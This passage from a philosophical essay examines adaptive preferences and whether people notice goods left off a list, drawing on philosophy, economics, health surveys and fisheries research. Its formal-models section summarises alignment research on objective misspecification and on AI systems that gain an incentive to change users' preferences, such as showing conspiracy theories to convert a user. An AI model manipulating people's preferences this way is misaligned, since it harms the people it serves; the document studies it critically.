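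Breakey reaches a similar position with a different argument. He defends what he calls Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, in which people stop wanting something because the want was making them unhappy. He thinks that others should respect such preferences when the person gives or refuses consent, but that the preferences should not determine which opportunities other people get, because giving up the want made sense only in that person's circumstances. Someone who concludes that the thing is not worth having for anyone makes the same mistake as the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

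This helps the committee. The daughter's indifference is a good reason not to send her to a boatyard against her will, but the committee shouldn't conclude from it that her grandchildren will never need one. Still, discounting her indifference only removes an argument against boatyards and doesn't provide one in their favor. The citizens are equally indifferent to stilt-walking and Latin verse, and the committee cannot provide everything that nobody has asked for.

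A better procedural test might give more weight to a person's contentment the more kinds of life they have tried. The singer, who tried singing, would pass this test, while the daughter's contentment would be in doubt. Nobody can try everything, so someone has to choose what to sample, and the choice will reflect some view about what might be worthwhile. But this requires much less than a list of goods, since suspecting that something may be good is enough reason to try it. The result would also be a matter of degree, which is less tidy than a verdict that a preference is or isn't adaptive but probably more accurate.

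Breakey suggests another way to find goods without assuming in advance what they are. People adapt to a great deal, but when they are powerless in nearly everything, they tend to become passive and resigned, and remain unhappy. He takes this as a hint that everyone needs some control over their own life, and suggests that the limits of adaptation might help theorists separate needs from wants. A committee could look for things that people never get used to lacking, but it would miss the goods that they do get used to lacking, which are the most likely to be left off a list.

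### Is adaptation the problem?

All these tests assume that adaptation has something to do with what makes a preference problematic. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey (2018) takes no position on whether the usual examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it cannot be because they are adaptive.

A comparison makes this plausible. Suppose the daughter has a neighbour who grew up beside a working boatyard, tried the work and was bored by it from the first day. Neither of them wants to build boats. If a life without accomplishment is worse, both have the worse life, although only the daughter adapted. Otherwise, the daughter's history hasn't harmed her.

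That seems right about how well their lives go, but their preferences still differ as evidence. The neighbour tried boatbuilding, so the committee can learn something about it from his boredom. It can learn hardly anything from the daughter's indifference, even if that indifference happens to be correct. The worry about incomplete lists is about evidence, so it survives Dorsey's objection, although the objection does rule out calling a life impoverished just because the person living it has adapted.

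The philosopher Harriet Baber, on whose work Breakey draws, doubts that the standard cases involve adaptation. She argues that the deprived people Nussbaum describes would choose better lives if they had the option and knew about it, and that they are badly off because they are not getting what they would prefer. In Breakey's view, Vasanti, the woman in the abusive marriage, never came to prefer the abuse. She had learned that nothing she did would help, and perhaps also that her wishes did not count. He quotes a similar conclusion from Miriam Teschl and Flavio Comim, who wrote that the capability theorists' work was really an "analysis of resignation".

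This is encouraging if we hope that people will notice what a list leaves out. If the women in the best-known examples still wanted something better, they had a complaint but lacked the confidence to make it or someone to listen. A reformer could help by telling them that their wishes matter and that their situation can change, which is easier than creating a desire from nothing. But their cases would then be weaker evidence than they first appear for the claim that wants disappear. Encouraging the daughter to speak would not produce a complaint, because she is neither resigned nor afraid.

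Elizabeth Barnes's objection concerns the many disabled people who say that their lives go well, whom theorists may be too ready to disbelieve. According to Begon, Barnes argues that capability theorists must regard a disabled life as lacking one or more basic goods. On her argument, they must then either dismiss this contentment as a way of coping with misfortune or admit that the capability in question is not essential. Barnes defends the mere-difference view, that being disabled makes a person different but does not by itself make them worse off. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, she complains that her critics overlook the special epistemic factors at work when philosophers discuss disability.

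Begon partly defends the capability theorists. She agrees that dismissing the testimony of every disabled person who is content would be insulting, and thinks that their preferences should ordinarily count. But she denies that all such preferences should guide justice, and her distinction lets theorists set some aside without calling anyone irrational. Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences*, similarly warns against mistaking a different culture's idea of the good life, or a sensible response to bad conditions, for adaptation. She recommends starting by assuming that people generally desire their own flourishing.

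Barnes's point is a warning to anyone who finds the boatyard story convincing. Readers who prize achievement will be inclined to explain away the daughter's contentment, much as non-disabled theorists have explained away the contentment of disabled people. But disabled people usually have some idea of the alternative, because they live among people who have the abilities they lack, and those who became disabled as adults can remember having them. The daughter has little more than her mother's stories. It would be reasonable to trust a contented person more when she knows something about the alternative, whether or not a theorist approves of her choice.

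In a later article, Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in her life and good for her from another. At forty, the boatbuilder had good reason to hope for a future that included a yard. By fifty her wants have changed, and going back to work with frozen fingers might be worse for her than a quiet life. Her contentment at fifty can therefore be sound without showing that the closure was good for her at forty. If the committee questions people only after they have adapted, it hears only how the closure looks from the later point. To learn what people lost, it would have to ask about the future of someone who has not yet adapted, such as a child whose tastes are still open.

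### If nobody would miss it

Suppose the committee now does everything a critic could ask. It tells people how their wants probably formed, reopens the boatyards, lets everyone work in one for as long as they like, circulates the old memoirs and allows years for discussion. At the end, nobody misses building boats or any other difficult achievement. The example assumed that difficult achievement is good for people in itself. Perhaps that assumption was false, and the list never had a gap.

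Subjectivists, who think that what is good for people depends on what they want, accept this conclusion. On the most plausible version of their view, something is good for a person if she would want it for herself when she was well informed and thinking clearly. The view is attractive because it seems odd to say that accomplishment, for example, benefits a person who would not care about it even then.

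But a subjectivist doesn't have to side with the original committee, which never let anyone try anything. If a season in a boatyard would have won the daughter over, then on this view she was missing something good, even though she never felt the lack of it. Baber similarly counts what the people in Nussbaum's examples would prefer if they knew of other options. So subjectivists can agree that a list has left out a good that nobody misses, as long as someone would miss it after learning all about it.

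Subjectivists have difficulty saying what learning all about a way of life involves, because trying it changes the person. If the daughter loves boatbuilding after two winters, she may have discovered its value, or she may have grown attached to something she worked hard at. People who have used heroin often want it badly, but few subjectivists would conclude that it is good for them. Subjectivists therefore have to decide which experiences inform a person's wants and which distort them. If they decide by asking whether the thing experienced is good, they give up their theory.

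Objectivists agree with Richard Arneson, whom Terlazzo quotes, that a person's good is "fixed independently of her attitudes and opinions towards it". On this view, the citizens' indifference after full reflection would not show that accomplishment is worthless, because they might have become unable to appreciate it. Similarly, if a whole people reflected carefully and still cared nothing for friendship, many readers would sooner conclude that something had gone wrong with them than that friendship had no value for them.

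If no amount of informed indifference counts against a supposed good, objectivists may have no way of being shown wrong. Enthusiasts for fox-hunting or fasting could add their pursuits to the list and attribute everyone else's lack of interest to adaptation. A sensible objectivist will therefore treat informed indifference as evidence against a claim, though not proof. Breakey's view of objective goods gives this approach some support. He suggests that values, even objective ones, may be meeting places between a person's will and the world around them. If so, something that moved nobody under any conditions is very unlikely to be a good.

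Nussbaum takes a position between the two, since she treats informed desire as evidence of what is good but not as what makes it good. She could therefore ignore indifference among people who had only ever lived with five goods. But she also hopes that people from many cultures can agree on the central capabilities by testing their moral judgments against their ideas of a flourishing life. If people across many cultures knew hard accomplishment well and were still indifferent to it, she would lose the agreement her political project needs. She might still believe that accomplishment is good, but she would have trouble justifying a public list that included it.

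Nussbaum's answer seems the most useful for someone revising a list, because it gives weight to what people want after they have had a good, without giving the final word to people who never had it. Under this answer, anyone who claims that a list is missing a good must either find people who have had it and want to keep it, or give an argument for it that doesn't depend on anyone's wanting it. The circularity that Begon describes is still a risk if theorists exclude everyone who disagrees.

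## Formal models of preferences that follow supply

Two of the four premises in the argument about incomplete lists are precise enough to model mathematically. One is that optimizing for listed goods makes unlisted ones scarce, which computer scientists have modelled. The other is that people who live with the scarcity stop feeling it, which economists have modelled as a change in tastes. Working through the models shows which assumptions the argument depends on, but not how quickly real tastes change.

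### Why an unlisted good runs short

The clearest result on scarcity comes from research on artificial intelligence, where designers must give a machine an objective but cannot write down everything they care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes. A person values all of them, and what the person values stays the same throughout. The person gives a machine an objective that mentions only J of the attributes (J < L). All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, and each has a minimum level.

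Like a planner with an incomplete list, the machine can always score higher by moving resources from an unmentioned attribute to a mentioned one. So if the process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum.

The person may still come out ahead, because the mentioned attributes have risen. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the losses eventually outweigh the gains under two conditions. The first is, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds if returns diminish steeply enough, along with some technical assumptions. The second is that the floor of at least one unmentioned attribute is low enough for its loss to be serious. Then, for any level of well-being, a low enough floor guarantees that the machine will eventually push the person below that level.

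Their example is a website that ranks posts. Its designers value the sum of four scores, which measure advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. No score can fall below zero, and the squares of the four scores cannot add up to more than 100. The best possible ranking scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the other two, for a total of about 14.1. The total rises at first because the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being to trade away, so anyone who judged the objective by its early results would approve of it.

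With a floor of zero, the site loses about 30% of its possible value, which is bad but not ruinous. So the theorem supports premise 1 as a claim about scarcity, provided that the goods compete for resources. The loss from scarcity depends on how much the missing good was worth.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. The machine could hold every unmentioned attribute constant, which would require someone to know what those attributes were. Or the person could replace the objective at regular intervals, each time mentioning the attributes that matter most in the current state. They prove that the second remedy leads to steady improvement if the machine wastes nothing and does not change the world too much between revisions. With diminishing returns, an attribute matters more at the margin as it becomes scarcer, so an omitted attribute would become more important until the person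 put it back on the list.

This is roughly the usual defence of revisable lists in mathematical form, and it works because the person's values stay fixed. If people want a thing less as it becomes scarcer, it may not become more important to them, and they may never put it back on the list.

Later work extends the worry about faulty objectives to some that depend on every attribute. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's objection that such an objective may still be too simple, and gives conditions under which it is catastrophic. In the paper's simplest model, where people regard no state of the world as perfect, misjudging a single state can lead to catastrophe. A railway controller might value three of the four possible settings of two switches correctly but give the top score to the fourth, which makes two trains collide.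 So adding a missing good to a list doesn't make the list safe, since the planner must also value it about right. But Cross and colleagues show only that some objectives that depend on every attribute are catastrophic, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers every objective that leaves something out.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, virtually any fixed objective about outcomes leads a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe. They also prove that limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable. Similarly, a less competent administration might leave a few boatyards open.

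Optimizing an imperfect measure does not always do harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the result depends on the gap between the measure and the true goal. If very large gaps are common enough, optimizing the measure further becomes useless or even harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) identifies a benign case, in which the goal and the gap together follow a normal distribution, so extreme gaps are very rare.

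### A gap that closes by itself

None of these models lets tastes change. The following one does. It is purely illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose people would devote a fifth of the country's resources to an unlisted good if they could choose, so its weight in their tastes starts at 0.20. The administration gives it a share of 0.02. Each year the weight moves a tenth of the way towards the supply, so the felt gap, which is the weight minus the supply, is 0.18 × 0.9^t after t years. Assume that people complain while the gap is above 0.05.

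| Year | Weight in current tastes | Felt gap | Shortfall by original tastes | Do people complain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.180 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.106 | 0.180 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.180 | Yes |
| 13 | 0.066 | 0.046 | 0.180 | No |
| 15 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.180 | No |
| 30 | 0.028 | 0.008 | 0.180 | No |

People stop complaining in year 13. A committee that first reviews the list in year 10 will hear that something is missing, but one that waits until year 15 will not, even though people are exactly as badly off by their original tastes as they were at the start.

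Even the earlier committee may not restore the supply people originally wanted. If it gives people what they now want, it will raise the supply to only 0.083, less than half of that amount. Supply then matches taste, so nobody has a reason to ask for more.

The dates depend on how fast tastes change. If the weight moved a fifth of the way each year, complaints would end in year 6 and both committees would miss the omission. If it moved a twentieth of the way each year, complaints would last until year 25 and both committees would notice the omission.

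Whether tastes adapt completely matters even more. In the model, the weight can fall all the way to 0.02, given enough time. If something in human nature or memory kept it from falling below 0.07, about a third of the original desire, the gap would never shrink to 0.05 and people would complain forever. If the weight settled slightly lower, at 0.065, complaint would last only until year 32, even though people would still want more than three times what they were getting.

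The supply also falls all at once, which is the easiest kind of loss to notice. If the administration instead cut it by 0.005 a year for thirty-six years, the supply would still fall to 0.02, but the gap would never reach 0.05, so no committee would hear a complaint, whenever it met. Tastes close a tenth of the gap each year, so the gap levels off where a tenth of it equals the yearly cut.

Two simplifications make silence more likely in the model than in practice. The model uses one number for everybody's tastes, but in a real population some people would adapt slowly or not at all, and a committee that listened to individuals might hear from them long after year 13. Complaints are also the committee's only source of information, so the model assumes premise 4.

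The loss in the table stays at 0.18 only because it is measured by the original tastes, and it almost disappears when measured by the tastes of year 30. The arithmetic does not determine which measure is right.

### When supply follows taste as well

In the illustrative model, the administration fixes the supply. If producers instead respond to what people buy, narrowing tastes can reduce the supply further. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, study this in an economy where people know that what they do now will affect what they enjoy later.

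They begin by proving that changeable tastes don't make a competitive economy inefficient if it has no other defect and people foresee how their tastes will change. People then choose which tastes to develop as sensibly as they choose what to buy, so any equilibrium is still Pareto optimal, meaning that no rearrangement could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

Albert and Hahnel then introduce a single defect, a good that costs its buyers more than it costs society to supply. In an example adapted from theirs, the overpriced good is concerts. Music lessons now make concerts more enjoyable later, and cookery lessons do the same for dinners. According to standard theory, people go to fewer concerts when concerts are expensive. But someone who expects the high price will also realize that she will have fewer chances to benefit from music lessons, so she learns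 to cook instead. When the concerts take place, she cares less about them and buys fewer tickets than the standard theory predicts.

Albert and Hahnel prove this by elimination. They consider five ways demand for the good might respond to the overcharge and show that only a fall in the demand curve itself is consistent with people doing the best they can for themselves. Since everyone reasons the same way and producers follow demand, the supply of concerts ends up further below the optimum than if tastes were fixed. The shortfall also grows over time ("snowballs") because people with more years to prepare retrain their tastes more thoroughly.

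An incomplete list can create the same kind of bias even without prices. If the administration provides no timber, land or teachers for boatbuilding, a girl who can see this has a good reason not to learn woodwork.

Albert and Hahnel judge every possible course of a life by the total satisfaction it brings, so the theorem does not assume that anyone's original tastes were better. Each person in the model chooses what is best for her at the prices she faces. They call the process "rational self-warping" because these sensible individual choices together make the bias worse. They measure the drift in quantities of goods, so people's loss of well-being may not grow at the same rate.

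People who retrained their tastes on purpose, like Elster's character planners, could tell a committee what they had given up. Albert and Hahnel agree, and say the loss becomes invisible only if people adjust unconsciously or forget that they adjusted. The people in their model live forever, which makes forgetting seem unlikely. In a real population, the people who chose cooking over music die, and their children grow up among cooks without having made that choice.

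### Preferring what one already has

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker reaches related conclusions without assuming foresight. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), he uses "adaptive preferences" to mean people's general tendency to value their present situation more highly than they would if they were in a different one. He doesn't imply that anything is wrong with such preferences, and he counts fixed preferences as a special case.

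His definition compares two ways of living, x and y, and assumes that people's tastes gradually adjust to whichever they have. Preferences are adaptive if anyone who prefers y to x while used to x still prefers y once she is used to y. Under this definition, a Berliner who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris once she is used to living there. The definition also allows for someone who prefers Berlin while living there but would prefer Paris if she lived in Paris.

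In an example with two goods, von Weizsäcker shows how such tastes magnify the effect of a price change. With his numbers, doubling a good's relative price cuts its consumption, relative to the other good, by 29% at first and by half once tastes have adjusted. The effect is in the same direction as in Albert and Hahnel's result, but here it comes from habit alone. Tastes change proportionally less than consumption, however. If relative consumption fell to a hundredth of its old level, the good's relative weight in people's tastes would fall only to a tenth.

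Von Weizsäcker's main theorem concerns what he calls improvement sequences. In such a sequence, people who are used to A prefer B and move to it; once used to B, they prefer C, and so on. He proves that if preferences are adaptive, such a sequence cannot return to where it began, even though tastes change along the way.

His short version of the proof assumes that satisfaction has a numerical score, and that any way of living scores highest with people who are used to it. If people used to A prefer B, then B scores higher than A by their tastes. Once they move to B and get used to it, its score can only go up or stay the same. If they then prefer C, moving there raises the score again. Because every move raises the score, it can never return to its starting point, so the people can't return to A.

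The general proof does not use scores, but it assumes that tastes vary smoothly and regularly and that more of everything is better. Without these conditions, people might prefer B when used to A, C when used to B, and A when used to C. Those preferences fit the definition but go in a circle.

If citizens welcomed each change that squeezed out an unlisted good, because each brought them something they wanted more at the time, the changes form an improvement sequence. The theorem then implies that no further series of changes they would welcome can take them back to where they started.

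People who welcomed every step may still have lost something. In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, Vanberg objects that people also acquire a taste for alcohol and tobacco by steps, and that it is much less plausible that they would agree to the whole path in advance. Von Weizsäcker himself suggests that a regular smoker may be stuck in an inferior position, but he remains committed to the general theory. In *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024), he argues that a large body of experimental findings about imperfect rationality is consistent with it.

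### Small steps and single votes

If people tend to prefer what they have, majorities will tend to vote to keep it. Von Weizsäcker thinks that a society which put every change to a vote would stagnate. His remedy is to let individuals go ahead without majority approval. An entrepreneur may launch a product that most people would have voted against but come to like once it exists. Compulsion can have the same effect. The Prussian kings had great trouble getting their subjects to eat potatoes, but the subjects later came to prefer them.

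He also describes local optima, positions that no small change would improve but a larger one could. Britain, Germany and Switzerland pay for health care in very different ways, and he believes that voters in each country strongly prefer their own system. He guesses that one of the three is the best, in which case the other two countries could improve by switching but won't.

Small steps could sometimes restore a good that people would reject in a single vote. The illustrative model can show this if tastes adapt only three-quarters of the way to supply. The weight then settles at 0.20 minus three-quarters of the shortfall in supply. With a supply of 0.02, the weight is 0.065. This is the case in which people want more but have stopped complaining.

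If they vote for whichever level of supply is closer to their current weight, they reject a jump to 0.20, which is 0.135 away from that weight, because the present supply is only 0.045 away. But they accept 0.10, which is 0.035 away. Once they are used to that, their weight settles at 0.125 and they accept 0.14. Later they accept 0.16, and so on towards 0.20. They approve every step, including the last ones, which they would have rejected at the beginning.

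If tastes move a tenth of the way each year, people will not accept the second proposal until 24 years after the first vote. Small steps can work only if people keep some of their original want. If tastes adapt completely, people who have 0.02 want exactly 0.02 and would vote against 0.03 as well.

Von Weizsäcker points out a further obstacle when tastes could settle in more than one position. A path of welcome changes may lead from a worse position to a better one, but people may have to borrow to afford its early stages. They would be unlikely to do so unless they knew where the path led.

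Silent voters may be willing to accept more of a good, but the committee also has to think of offering it. Von Weizsäcker's entrepreneurs may therefore be more useful than his small steps, since one person with an unusual taste can start something without persuading a committee that a good is missing.

Vanberg argues that von Weizsäcker's theory could justify skipping the votes and imposing the result when a reformer is sure that the end of the path is better, much as a parent makes a child practise the piano. He argues that this would be inconsistent with von Weizsäcker's own respect for free choice. The objection seems right, because people who would accept a series of steps have not necessarily consented to having the final result imposed all at once.

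### Whose preferences should count

The reformer and the voters disagree about which tastes should be used to judge the outcome. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem for AI systems that serve people and may also change what those people want. In the usual model, a machine takes actions in a changing environment and tries to maximize a fixed reward function, which stands for a person's preferences. The paper adds a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind. It determines how the person evaluates each action, and the machine's actions can alter it.

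In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. In his natural state, Bob never wants to be shown them, even if he later becomes a believer. As a believer, he would always want to see them. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so someone has to choose which set to judge policies by.

One option is to judge each moment by what Bob wants at that moment. The first conspiracy theory then scores −100 because he hates it, but it converts him, so each later one scores +100. Over more than two steps, the best policy is to convert him. A system that maximizes satisfaction measured this way therefore has an incentive to give people tastes that are easy to satisfy, even if its designers never intended this. Premise 3 doesn't depend on this incentive, but an administration that had it would be even slower to bring back a good that people had stopped wanting.

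Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what it would mean for a system to serve someone whose preferences change.

| Definition | Preferences that judge the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Can lock people into old preferences or make them miserable |
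| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people develop better preferences, and can still lead to bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those of each moment, with no departure from their natural development | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those of the present, looking one step ahead | Weakens the system and still allows influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
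| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Someone must decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as high as inaction | Inaction may be the only policy that passes |

Judging by initial preferences can protect a good that people are about to forget, and it would have kept the boatyards open. But it would also have preserved the wish of Victorian wives to be obedient, if they wanted that when first asked. It can be cruel, too. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

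ParetoUD is the most interesting of the eight for unlisted goods because it counts preferences that a person could develop but may never have. If someone who has never built anything would love building after two winters, that possible preference is enough to block the closing of the last yard. But her present preference, which reflects only the expense, is enough to block the opening of a new one. The rule protects whichever option counts as inaction, so it would help prevent the loss of a good but would also help prevent its return once it was gone.

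These examples are deliberately simple, and they show that each definition can fail but not how often it would. Better information would not remove the difficulty, though, since Carroll and colleagues already assume that the designer knows every preference the person could have and how each action would change it. *Constructive Alignment*, a 2026 response, gives up on finding a neutral rule. It treats influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself, and recommends governing it openly. That is sensible, although whoever governs this influence will still have to judge which changes are for the better.

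## Surveys and comparisons between generations

Surveys can be used to study how quickly and how completely real wants fade. To find out how often people who lack a good fail to report it, a researcher needs evidence of the lack besides the person's own answer, such as a blood-pressure reading, an income record or a count of fish. Most of the useful studies are therefore about health, money and the natural environment, where such records exist.

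### Illness in India

Sen's example of widows is the most quoted case. In 1944 the All India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed the area around Singur, near Calcutta. *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal, 1949) reported what appears to be the survey that Sen uses.

Sen and Nussbaum both report that 2.5% of the widows called their health "ill" or "indifferent", but for the widowers Sen gives 48.5% and Nussbaum gives 45.6%. Most likely, 45.6% of the widowers answered "indifferent" and 2.9% answered "ill", and Nussbaum mistakenly gave the first figure as the total for both. No widow called her health indifferent. Sen found this especially striking because illness has fairly objective signs, whereas people who call their health indifferent are comparing it with something better that they think they might have had.

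The comparison has weaknesses that matter more than the missing 2.9%. Widowers in rural Bengal often remarried and widows seldom did, so the widows may well have been younger on average. But age could hardly explain why the figure for "indifferent" was zero. Sen believes it was zero because the widows expected nothing better, but it could also be because they thought it improper to complain to an official, or because the interviewers seldom offered them the middle answer.

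In *Health: perception versus observation* (2002), Sen made a similar point by comparing whole populations. Kerala, in southern India, had the country's longest life expectancy and its highest rate of reported illness. In Bihar, in the north, people lived shorter lives, had much worse schools and medical services, and reported very little illness. People in the United States reported the same diseases at even higher rates than people in Kerala. Anyone who relied on these reports would conclude that Bihar was the healthiest of the three.

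Kerala still reports the most illness. According to *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants*, its rate of reported illness was 112 per 1,000 people in 1995, twice the national figure of 56. By 2018 it was 294, compared with 79 for India as a whole.

Some of this difference is presumably real. People in Kerala live longer, so more of them have the chronic diseases of old age, and people who see doctors have diagnoses to report. Even where the difference is in perception, it need not involve what people want. A man in Bihar with a permanent cough may want very much to be well but not know that other men his age don't cough.

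In *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* (2009), S. V. Subramanian and colleagues tested Sen's claim on national survey data. They reasoned that if deprivation stops people from noticing illness, the most disadvantaged Indians should report less of it than others do. Instead, people with no education reported more sickness and worse health than the best educated, as one would expect if their answers were roughly accurate. They concluded that researchers should be less dismissive of what poor people say about their own health.

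This result counts against a strong version of Sen's claim, that deprivation makes people report less illness than the well-off do. It doesn't rule out the weaker claim that deprivation makes people underreport their illness. Suppose that 40% of uneducated people and 15% of educated people are ill, and that the educated report every illness while the uneducated report only half of theirs. A survey would then show illness in 20% of the uneducated and 15% of the educated. The uneducated would still report more illness, as Subramanian and colleagues found, even though half of their illness is missing from the data.

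Measuring what people leave out of survey answers requires examining the respondents. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared survey answers on high blood pressure and lung disease with diagnostic tests of the same people, and found that the answers substantially understated both. But high blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so people can fail to report it without having adapted to it. A better test of adaptation is whether people with similar ailments rate their health differently. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, looked for such differences by comparing older Indians' ratings of their own health with more objective signs of disability and illness. They found that the region a woman lived in generally had a significant effect on how she perceived her health.

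*Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* cites a 1997 review in which Idler and Benyamini found that people's ratings of their own health improved predictions of who would die in most of the studies they examined. The ratings therefore contained information that the other measures in those studies missed. Ratings can improve these predictions and still be too high in places where everyone is in poor health, because predicting who will die first depends only on how people compare with those around them.

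### Money and work

The Indian surveys covered different people at a single time, so they cannot show anyone adapting. Panel surveys follow the same people over several years. Burchardt (2004), in *One man's rags are another man's riches*, used ten years of the British Household Panel Survey to compare people with the same income but different income histories.

Imagine three neighbours who each have £20,000 a year. One has had it all along, one used to have £30,000 and one used to have £10,000. If people judged their finances only by the amount, all three would be equally satisfied. If they compared it with their own past, the neighbour who had come down would be the least satisfied and the one who had come up the most. Burchardt found half of this pattern over longer periods. People whose incomes had fallen were less satisfied than people whose incomes had been steady, but people whose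 incomes had risen were no more satisfied. She concluded that people adapt to gains, and less so to losses. (From one year to the next the results were odder, since people whose income had just risen were also less satisfied than the steady group, and she did not treat them as firm evidence of adaptation.)

If people adapt to losing other goods as slowly as they adapt to losing income, the boatbuilder in the imagined country would go on missing her yard for years. The committee would then have more time to notice her loss and revise its list than if she adapted quickly.

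Burchardt found that people who have always had a low income are more satisfied than people on the same income who once had more. This is a mild form of what Sen would expect. But people whose income has fallen may also be less satisfied because they are still paying off a mortgage they took out when their income was higher. Burchardt adjusted for changes in family size and disability, and for the social groups with which people might compare themselves, but those adjustments would not account for the mortgage.

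Her later study of people born in 1970, whose aspirations varied with their social background, comes closer to lifelong habituation because it concerns what people hope for rather than how they feel about a change. But low aspirations are hard to interpret. A boy who doesn't mention university may not want to go, or he may want to go but think his chances are too small to mention it.

*Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008), by Andrew Clark, Ed Diener and colleagues, examined twenty years of German panel data. People's life satisfaction tended to return to roughly its earlier level after marriage, divorce, the death of a spouse or the birth of a child, but men, at least, showed little sign of getting used to unemployment. *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (2016), by Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, covers almost 54,000 people in Germany and found a similar pattern for poverty.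 Satisfaction fell when people became poor and stayed down for as long as the poverty lasted.

These results are strong evidence against the view that people get used to everything. However, poor and unemployed people in Germany are regularly reminded of what they lack, because they live among people with money and jobs and have bills to pay every month. The boatbuilder's daughter has hardly any such reminders. The panels also track what happens after a person's circumstances change, so someone who has been poor since birth contributes little to the estimate. The widows near Calcutta may have been in a similar position.

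Recovered satisfaction is also weaker evidence of adapted wants than it seems. A man whose satisfaction has returned to normal five years after his wife's death still wishes she were alive, and would probably say so at once if asked what was missing from his life. The panels show people regaining their satisfaction, but a committee that asked about losses directly might hear of many that no longer affect satisfaction scores.

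David Clark (2007) found that the available evidence from poor countries suggests adaptation "is not ubiquitous". His working paper, *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being*, predates the 2009 review that Robeyns quotes. He also saw some evidence that where people do adapt, the process takes a different and far less damaging form than the one philosophers discuss. He points out that if the poor generally did suppress their hopes, this would be a problem for economists who measure satisfaction and also for capability theorists and development researchers, many of whom draw up their accounts of a good life partly by asking poor people what they value.

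### Each generation's idea of normal

Everyone already recognizes income and jobs as goods. Research on the natural environment comes closer to the case of a good that people no longer notice, because it has found people who do not know there was anything to lose. Each generation's tendency to take the conditions of its own youth as normal is called a shifting baseline.

The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly introduced the idea of shifting baselines in a one-page 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its own career as the baseline and measures later losses from there. The stocks have shrunk again by the time the next generation starts work, and that lower level becomes the new baseline. One of his examples was a colleague's grandfather who, in the 1920s, was annoyed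 by the bluefin tuna that kept tangling in his mackerel nets off Denmark. Pauly complained that his field had no accepted way to use such stories.

Ten years later, researchers tested the idea on 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over about sixty years. The old fishers listed five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the young fishers did. On their best days, the old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as the young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realized that large fish had ever been common, although people who had caught them were still alive.

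In Brazil, 73% of the older fishers who used beach seines (nets hauled in from the shore) recognized that one species of shark had been overfished, according to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*. Beginners also knew that there were few of these sharks, but they thought the species was naturally rare rather than depleted. Fish that an earlier generation had ignored or used as bait had become the main catch.

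Generations differ on average, but individuals within them vary widely. In *Fishers' knowledge detects ecological decay in the Mediterranean Sea*, novices named an average of 2.5 depleted commercial species and veterans 5.4. Of the novices, 46% thought that no seabed species had declined, whereas every veteran could name at least one that had. But experience accounted for only about 17% of the variation in how many species people named, and more than half of the novices knew of some decline on the seabed, so a committee that consulted individuals would have found young people with useful knowledge.

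*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviews 73 studies from thirty countries, which contained 77 measures of how people perceived environmental change. Older people had a higher baseline than younger people in 55 of the 64 measures that gave a clear result. The pattern was strongest for fish and other natural resources (22 of 23) and weaker for climate (24 of 31). If the unclear measures are counted as not showing the pattern, the overall share falls from 86% to 71%.

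Counting results in this way gives a tiny effect the same weight as a huge one, and some of the effects were tiny. Researchers who found no difference between generations of fishers may not have published their results. About four-fifths of the measures came from people such as fishers and farmers, whose work requires them to notice nature, so they show little about office workers. Every study was a survey of people of different ages at a single time, and none followed the same people as they grew older. Older people may also remember the past as richer than it was, though Soga and Gaston doubt that this explains much, because nearly all the studies come from places where the environment has deteriorated.

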